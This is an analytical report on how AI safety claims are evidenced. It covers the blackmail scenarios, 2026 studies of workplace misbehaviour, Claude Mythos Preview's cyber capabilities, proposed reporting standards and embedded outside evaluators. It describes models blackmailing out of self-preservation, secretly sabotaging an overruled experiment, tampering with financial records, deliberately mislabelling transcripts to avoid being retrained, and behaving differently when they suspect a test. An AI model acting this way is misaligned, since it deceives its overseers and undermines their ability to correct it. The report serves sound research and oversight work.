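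### The case for extreme scenarios

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has defended the use of unrealistic scenarios, arguing that the study was red-teaming. Measuring how often a model misbehaves takes careful controls and realistic conditions, but in his view one clear failure is enough to show that safety training can fail badly. Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in strange situations, so even one case of blackmail shows a gap in that training. The case is also not an ordinary jailbreak, since nobody in the scenario asks the model to do anything harmful.

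Hubinger agrees that research on scheming needs better controls when it makes claims about likelihood, but he disagrees that researchers should avoid words such as "believes" and "wants". He argues that if a model plays a character, users have to deal with that character's beliefs and goals, and that technical substitutes for these words would only make the papers harder to read. He was especially alarmed by the runs without an assigned goal, where the model seemed to act for "just self-preservation". Anthropic's post was more cautious about these runs, saying that faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up might also have played a part.

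This is a convincing defence of the experiment but a weaker one of how Anthropic presented the results. One transcript would have been enough to prove that blackmail was possible, but Anthropic put a chart of percentages at the top of its post, and readers naturally take a 96% blackmail rate as a measure of how a model tends to behave.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is what matters. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern would show which. The June study found a repeated pattern within its own scenario, where the behaviour recurred dozens of times. Further experiments are needed to show whether the pattern extends to other situations.

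Peer review has not settled any of this. As of July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues had found no evidence that any of the main studies they cited as evidence for scheming, including Anthropic's, had been peer reviewed. No peer-reviewed version of the blackmail study appears to have come out by December 2026. Anthropic published both follow-ups on its own research blog, and *Lessons from a Chimp* is itself a preprint.

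### What newer models do

Newer models mostly refuse to act harmfully in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a preprint about a way of prompting models to reason through ethical problems, reran versions of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies. Its authors had predicted that their method would reduce harmful actions, but the models took none even without it. In the espionage scenario, the models refused outright. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit a length limit, but in each of those the model had rejected blackmail in its reasoning up to that point. The authors concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

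In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explained how it changed its own models and traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. The team thinks that in an unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character in fiction might.

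The team tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training added | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A much larger set of such examples | About 1% |
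| A small set of chats in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice | About 1% |

The last result is the most informative. The advice chats look nothing like the test, so a model that improves after training on them has probably learned something more general than how to pass it. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. They caution that this score reflects their current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

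Press coverage of this work left out caveats, which made the results sound more reassuring. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored full marks and that the problem was "considered solved". But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, so their scores are weak evidence of better behaviour elsewhere. In situations very different from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The Jerusalem Post reported the same perfect scores but added that Anthropic still treated the problem as active.

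Newer models do misbehave in newer scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for failures in simulated workplaces, then ran each scenario they found 20 times on each model. In one, a project leader has overruled an AI research assistant's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, although many interfered openly. In another scenario, a company founder asks the AI to alter records that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

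Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with. With only 20 runs, a model that misbehaves 10% of the time would show no failures about one time in eight.

In their best-controlled experiment, they asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When told that developers would instead train out the behaviour labelled compliant, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have influenced the labels. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this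 kind of comparison.

The effect was much smaller in other companies' models, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model now declined to give a label.

### Awareness of being tested

In the June study, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4 behaved differently when it concluded that the scenario was a test. The researchers told the model that it was in either an evaluation or real use and asked it to work out which before acting.

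| What Opus 4 concluded | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

Anthropic inferred that its main results might understate the danger, since the model behaved worse when it thought the situation was real. It also suggested that models normally assume the situation is real unless someone raises the question.

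One other possible explanation for the figures is that the notice made Opus 4 more careful. Even if the model had blackmailed in every run where it reached no conclusion, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. The rate was also well below 86% in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. The researchers also did not control which conclusion the model reached, so a run that was already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to include the conclusion that the situation was real. Anthropic acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

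The 2026 results do not settle whether suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more often than any other model. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not write that it might be in a test, but a model can suspect a test without writing so.

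Awareness of testing therefore cannot explain the original blackmail, because Opus 4 blackmailed less when it thought it was being tested. It is a bigger problem for the reassuring results. Models trained since June 2025 may have read about the now-famous blackmail scenario, so a score of 0% could mean that a model has better values or that it recognises the story of Alex and Kyle. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their training experiments by using models whose initial training had ended before the study came out. Those models improved without having read about the scenario, so recognising the story cannot explain the whole change.

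Unpublished scenarios would make a better test of current models, but outsiders cannot rerun a scenario they have never seen. An evaluator independent of the developers could write its own scenarios, keep them private while using them, and publish them after replacing them with new ones.

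## Claude Mythos Preview and proposed rules for reporting safety claims

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. Critics have a harder time checking Anthropic's claims about this model than its blackmail experiments, which they could rerun. Anthropic described the model at unusual length, but some of its most important conclusions depend on evidence that few people outside the company have seen.

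Researchers have proposed several sets of rules for what a developer should disclose when it makes claims like these. The rules cover evidence from tests, so a company could follow all of them without saying which safeguards it uses.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Outsiders therefore had no published rule to check the decision against.

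Five substantial documents about the model became public:

- The system card, more than 240 pages long, covers the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the danger that the model, while working inside an organisation, acts on its own in ways that lead to serious harm. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".
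- Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the software flaws that the model found for Anthropic.
- The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the institute's own tests.
- The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published an analysis of what the model means for cybersecurity. Its director, Alexander Babuta, saw major improvements in automated vulnerability detection but was optimistic about the outlook, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*.

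Anthropic redacted parts of the risk update that it said could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. For the redactions in the sections on training, it gave only the commercial reason. One of these redactions follows a statement that Anthropic built no near-copies of its alignment tests for use in training, and readers cannot tell whether the missing text qualifies that statement. Technical staff at Anthropic could read the full version, and the company promised to show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

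Anthropic also volunteered embarrassing facts. A technical error gave the grading code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and a model that is graded on its reasoning may learn to hide it. The company corrected both reports within days. It removed a quotation from the system card that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but was from an older model. It also weakened a claim about a safeguard by clarifying that one test of its training monitor had covered a key component and not the whole system.

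Carlini and colleagues had a better reason for secrecy. They reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but more than 99% of those the model had found were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that withholding the details "makes some of our claims difficult to verify" and published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

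The hashes are a good way to make a secret claim checkable later, but they do not show that a flaw was serious or that the model found it without help. To assess severity, Anthropic relied on contractors it had hired, who checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, if this rate held, they would have more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the contractors the bugs that look most severe first, so the 198 were probably not a representative sample.

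### What outsiders confirmed and disputed

The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%).

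The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Journalists drew opposite conclusions from this report. The Spectator wrote that it "swept away the sceptics’ suspicions", while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the jury was "still out". The Spectator was right about weakly defended networks, but Quinn was right about well-defended ones, which the test did not cover.

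In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. It took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the first version had failed to take over, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers a different explanation in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one that Glasswing partners had been using since 7 April. If so, the institute's first report understated the capabilities of the model already in use, and most readers had no way of knowing this.

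Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed together: finding flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. The evidence on exploits was clear. Carlini and colleagues had reported that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while the previous model wrote two in several hundred attempts, although the test ran without some of the browser's defences. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

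The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced than earlier tools at finding problems. curl is a single project, and an unusually clean one, but its developers had less reason than Anthropic or its partners to be impressed.

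Some critics thought the restricted release was a marketing tactic. ShiftMag's *Claude Mythos Opens The Cybersecurity Pandora’s box* called it "doom marketing" and recalled that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too powerful to release, though anyone can now train such a model for under $100. It conceded that marketing can be true. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation for the restriction without vouching for it. The Spectator disagreed with the critics, arguing that Anthropic was sharing the model with its biggest rivals and would soon have been ridiculed if the model's powers were illusory. Green (2026), of the security consultancy S-RM, set aside the question of publicity and wrote that concern about such tools was genuine.

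The Spectator's argument makes a bluff unlikely but does not rule out exaggeration. Comparing Anthropic's stated reason with the evidence gives a better reply. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's skill with exploits was one of the main motives for the restricted release, and Epoch AI found the claim about that skill to be the best supported. Anthropic may also have welcomed the publicity.

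### The proposal for NeurIPS

Claims about Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities were easier to check, because outsiders had their own tests and some had access to the model. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders still cannot reproduce the claims that bear on safety, even though Anthropic disclosed a great deal. The four Oxford computer scientists want the NeurIPS conference to demand more evidence from papers that make such claims.

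They define a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe or controllable, or that its developer has reduced the risks to society, if the assertion is likely to influence governments, standards or purchasing. What the authors of the claim intended does not matter. A model counts as highly capable if its training exceeded either the EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations or SB 53's of 10^26. Only the lower number has any effect, since every model above the higher one also exceeds the lower. A paper about a smaller model falls under the rule if it reports a test of any of four dangerous abilities:

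- helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks autonomously
- copying itself
- deceiving people strategically

The claim must also make a judgement. "The model refused 94% of harmful prompts" is only a measurement, but it becomes a safety claim when authors use it to argue that a model is fit for release, stays below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. The distinction is useful, though the proposal blurs it by listing a bare 94% refusal rate among its examples of safety claims.

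Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a result in image recognition usually share their code, model and test set. A developer that reports a safety score may publish only the number. It may describe a red-teaming exercise on biological weapons in a few sentences, and state its overall conclusion about risk without publishing anything that would let a reader trace it back to a method.

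They cite as evidence the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers scored AI developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about the model itself. No developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has seen by remembering the answers.

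The index grades companies, not individual claims. It shows that disclosure is poor, but not that it gets worse as the stakes rise. Vishwarupe and colleagues base the second point on their own ratings of five kinds of claim. But some alarming results, including emergent misalignment and the original blackmail study, have been easy to reproduce. The pattern seems to apply mainly to reassuring claims about closed models, where the developer holds the evidence and benefits if people believe the claim.

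Under the proposal, authors would attach a claim inventory to their paper. For each safety claim they would list the evidence a reader needs, the uncertainties and the scope, meaning which version of the model they tested, in what setting, and with which filters and monitors running. They would also choose one of three tiers of disclosure:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may conclude |
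|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical claim |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full evidence for a confidential panel, and a public summary with reasons for redactions | A strong claim with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public explanation of why | Background only, and never that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

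The paper uses an invented example to show how the controlled tier would work. A company claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons. The panel reads the prompts and accepts the claim within its stated scope. Without revealing the prompts, it also tells readers that the model used to grade the answers disagreed with most human graders in about 8% of a sample, and that the company ignored this when it compared the result with the threshold.

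NeurIPS would start with only the inventory. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, spending 40 to 60 hours on each. Labels on published papers and penalties for abusing the tiers would follow in the third year. NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted any of this as of December 2026.

### How well the proposal answers its critics

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply to five objections. One is that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. They answer that experts can examine it in confidence, as medical ethics boards do with patient records and emergency response teams do with software flaws. This is convincing, because companies already show sensitive material to selected outsiders and the proposal mainly adds a public verdict.

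The proposed rules also deal well with the objection that a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Their scope statement would not remove the uncertainty, but readers would know where it lies. It would have prevented the confusion over the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

Their answer on conflicts of interest is less convincing. Reviewers would have to stand aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or recently taken money from the company. The main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes to serve, but an appendix also allows people from evaluators such as METR. The field is so small that NeurIPS might struggle to fill a panel under the stricter rule, while the looser one would bring back many of the people whose closeness to the companies worries critics. Reviewing five papers a year is probably manageable,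 but fifty might be too many.

The last two objections are that AI companies do not need a conference's approval and that stricter rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their best work because peer review confers legitimacy, and that if a company cannot meet even the controlled tier, readers learn something about its claim. This reply may hold for research papers, but Anthropic published its claims about Mythos Preview on its own website, which no conference rule covers, and the press still reported them. The proposal would change little for system cards unless regulators or large customers asked for the same inventory.

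### One Mythos Preview claim in the inventory

Anthropic's claim about automated research is a good test of the proposed rules, because the company admitted it could publish little of the evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by making two years of progress in one. The fear is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI faster than people can make it safe. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model".

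| Inventory entry | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Scope | Several versions of the model, as Anthropic's staff used them from 24 February 2026 with internal tools |
| Public evidence | Research task scores, a survey of 18 employees, three examples of the model's mistakes, a chart of capability over time |
| Evidence a reviewer still needs | All the benchmark scores, the survey answers, records of who made the recent research advances, the estimate that links productivity to progress |
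| Main uncertainty | The model's effect on the development of later models, which nobody had yet measured |
| Tier | Controlled, with a full panel |

The public evidence is inconclusive. Mythos Preview beat the best human scores on the research tasks, so Anthropic no longer treats those tasks as evidence that a model falls short. In the survey, one employee thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the employees, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. The main reason Anthropic gave for its conclusion was the judgement of the officer in charge of the policy, who relied on how staff were using the model.

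The chart fits poorly with the claim because it shows Anthropic's capability index rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research after interviewing the people involved, and called this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly".

Anthropic also cited reports from staff that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. It estimated that this speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Anthropic did not publish the estimate behind these figures, but a simple model gives an idea of it. Suppose progress speeds up by the productivity gain raised to some power e. If a gain of 40 doubles the pace, then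 40^e = 2 and e is about 0.19. The observed gain of 4 would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 30%. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace, and the model would cross the threshold. A reviewer would therefore want to see how Anthropic arrived at its number.

The controlled tier fits because the missing evidence is sensitive but can still be reviewed. Anthropic said it had given external reviewers extra detail about the research advances. Much of the material is commercially secret rather than dangerous, which the proposal allows in this tier. A full panel would have to review the material because the claim concerns a danger threshold.

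Until a panel published its verdict, the strongest defensible wording would be roughly: "Anthropic's staff judge that Mythos Preview cannot replace the company's researchers. The public evidence does not establish how much it speeds up AI research." If the panel agreed with Anthropic, the company could write: "An independent panel found adequate support for our conclusion that Mythos Preview, as we used it up to April 2026, had not doubled the pace of AI progress." Neither version covers what the model might do in the following months, although the threshold is meant to give early warning of that.

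### STREAM and results before and after safeguards

Two earlier proposals apply to the reports that companies publish with their models, which the NeurIPS rule would not cover. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations that starts with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They want developers to explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the test's quality.

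One trial in the Mythos Preview card shows why such detail helps. Biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, each of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for the 10 who used the previous model. Anthropic's threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8 errors. It also disclosed that an earlier comparison group had four days for the task instead of three. These details let readers see that the groups were small and that the improvement fell well short of Anthropic's threshold. Outsiders cannot rerun the trial, and STREAM is not designed to make that possible.

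FAR.AI, the nonprofit that later ranked companies' filters, asked for a different kind of completeness. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a developer should test each model twice, once without safeguards so that it refuses nothing, and once with the safeguards that users encounter. Neither result is enough alone:

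| | With safeguards, the model refuses reliably | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, no dangerous ability found** | Low risk, even if someone removes the safeguards | Perhaps safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Without safeguards, dangerous ability found** | Perhaps safe with restricted access, if the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model | Not fit for any release |

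Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025. They found that OpenAI had published results for o1 from both versions that seldom refused requests and the finished model. Anthropic had tested versions that seldom refused, and Google had tested only the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta had written a single vague sentence about weapons tests of Llama 3.1.

For the automated chemical and biological tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any version of Mythos Preview, with or without safety training. This is a sensible way to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities, but readers cannot tell from these scores how much the safeguards reduced them. Bowen and colleagues would want the results with and without safety training side by side.

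STREAM and the NeurIPS proposal help readers judge whether a test supports a conclusion, and FAR.AI's proposal helps them see what the safeguards contributed. All three cover a system as it was when tested. The NeurIPS scope statement comes closest to covering actual use, because authors must say whether they tested the production system and which filters were running. But a company could disclose a filter, report excellent results with it running, and switch it off a week later without breaking any of the three sets of rules.

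### What a statement of use should contain

A developer would have to make a separate commitment about what it runs. Anthropic came fairly close in the Mythos Preview card, where it wrote that it had developed stronger classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and "applied them to Claude Mythos Preview". Compared with what an adequate statement of use would need, that passage has several gaps:

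| Item | What the developer should state | What Anthropic stated about these classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The name and version of the safeguard, and what it blocks | Real-time classifiers for weapons content, with no version |
| Model version | The exact version or versions it protects | Mythos Preview, with no checkpoint |
| Products | Every app, programming interface and partner platform covered, and any exemptions | That exemptions exist, but not how many or for whom |
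| Internal use | Whether it runs on staff use, training and tests | Nothing in this passage; the risk update treats classifiers inside the company separately |
| Date | When it started running | No start date, and both "will apply" and "applied" in the same paragraph |
| Withdrawal | A promise to announce any removal or weakening, with a deadline | No promise |

The list should include internal use because the intrusions disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests without the public safeguards. The products matter because a safeguard may apply when people use a model through one product but not through another, as reporters found with Grok. Without a duty to announce withdrawal, a statement becomes less reliable over time, and readers cannot tell when it has stopped being true.

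A complete statement can be short, as in this invented example: "Since 1 March 2027, version 3 of our weapons filter has checked every prompt and answer for Model M, version 2, in our app and API. It does not run on partner platforms or for 40 exempt customers. Inside the company, it covers staff use but not capability tests. If we remove or weaken the filter, we will announce it within seven days."

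This would reveal little that attackers or competitors could use, because the developer can keep its thresholds, training data and list of exempt customers private. Admitting that a partner platform has no filter is riskier, because attackers would then know which platform to use. A developer could reasonably give that detail to a regulator first and publish it after fixing the problem. The promise about withdrawal would burden companies the most, because they adjust filters constantly. They would need to define what counts as weakening a filter, for example a rise of more than an agreed amount in the share of test attacks that succeed.

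A company could face penalties under SB 53 for a false statement of this kind if the statement concerned catastrophic risk. But someone would first have to discover that it was false, and would need access to the company's servers and records to do so.

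## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting people from other organisations work inside the companies as embedded evaluators. They can read internal documents, test unreleased models and question employees. They publish their findings after the company has had a chance to remove confidential material. By early December they had published one major assessment, which covered the speed of Anthropic's research but not whether any named safeguard was running.

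### METR's team at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to bring in a team of outsiders. The team would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help examine how the company trains its models. He committed Anthropic to doing this at once. Evaluators who did all of this could confirm the safeguards companies had announced, most of which no outsider had confirmed.

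A team from METR had started work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that they use company equipment, office space and internal tools, but that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings.

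Anthropic made the arrangement because it cannot publish all the evidence itself, as some of it would help criminals or competitors. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR had begun its first assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise. By 29 October the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to a little over six months of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

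### What METR found

METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

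The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Those numbers are relevant to the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On that guess, if the pace doubled, AI alone raised it by a factor of 1.8, just short of the threshold. If the pace tripled, the factor would be 2.6, which is above the threshold. The assessment therefore doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached it.

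Access also let outsiders compare a public claim with the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could read the unpublished report behind that sentence. In the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which nobody without access could have known.

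Readers of the assessment have a similar problem, because they can't see much of the evidence behind it. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would have been most useful.

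Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but an evaluator that sees more of a company's confidential information will presumably have more that it cannot publish.

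### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms. Two of the four organisations are new to this subject: Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

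| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
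| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to help monitor and debug training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

The assessors write their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Unlike the other assessors' findings, Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though some are published along the way. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

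Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

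Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction matters a great deal after the events of July. If a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion failed Transluce's tests badly, the board committee would know, but the public report would contain nothing about it.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

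Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the company's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may not have reduced Apollo's access, since Apollo had mentioned "scoped rules of access" from the start.

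Mowshowitz was glad that the pilots were happening at all, with credible partners and no law requiring OpenAI to take part, but he concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. His conclusion seems fair. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader access, though they have not settled the details.

### What the pilots could confirm

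None of the four had published results from these pilots by early December, but two of the pilots could produce evidence that a particular safeguard is running.

METR's pilot could test OpenAI's August rule on monitoring written reasoning, because METR will receive the monitoring records for the company's largest run. If the records are complete, METR could confirm that the monitors were on throughout, and the transcripts would show what the monitors missed. This would be outside confirmation of a named safeguard, but only for one run, and OpenAI's rule covers all runs. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a further METR assessment of the monitors themselves, after an earlier exercise in which METR looked for weaknesses in them.

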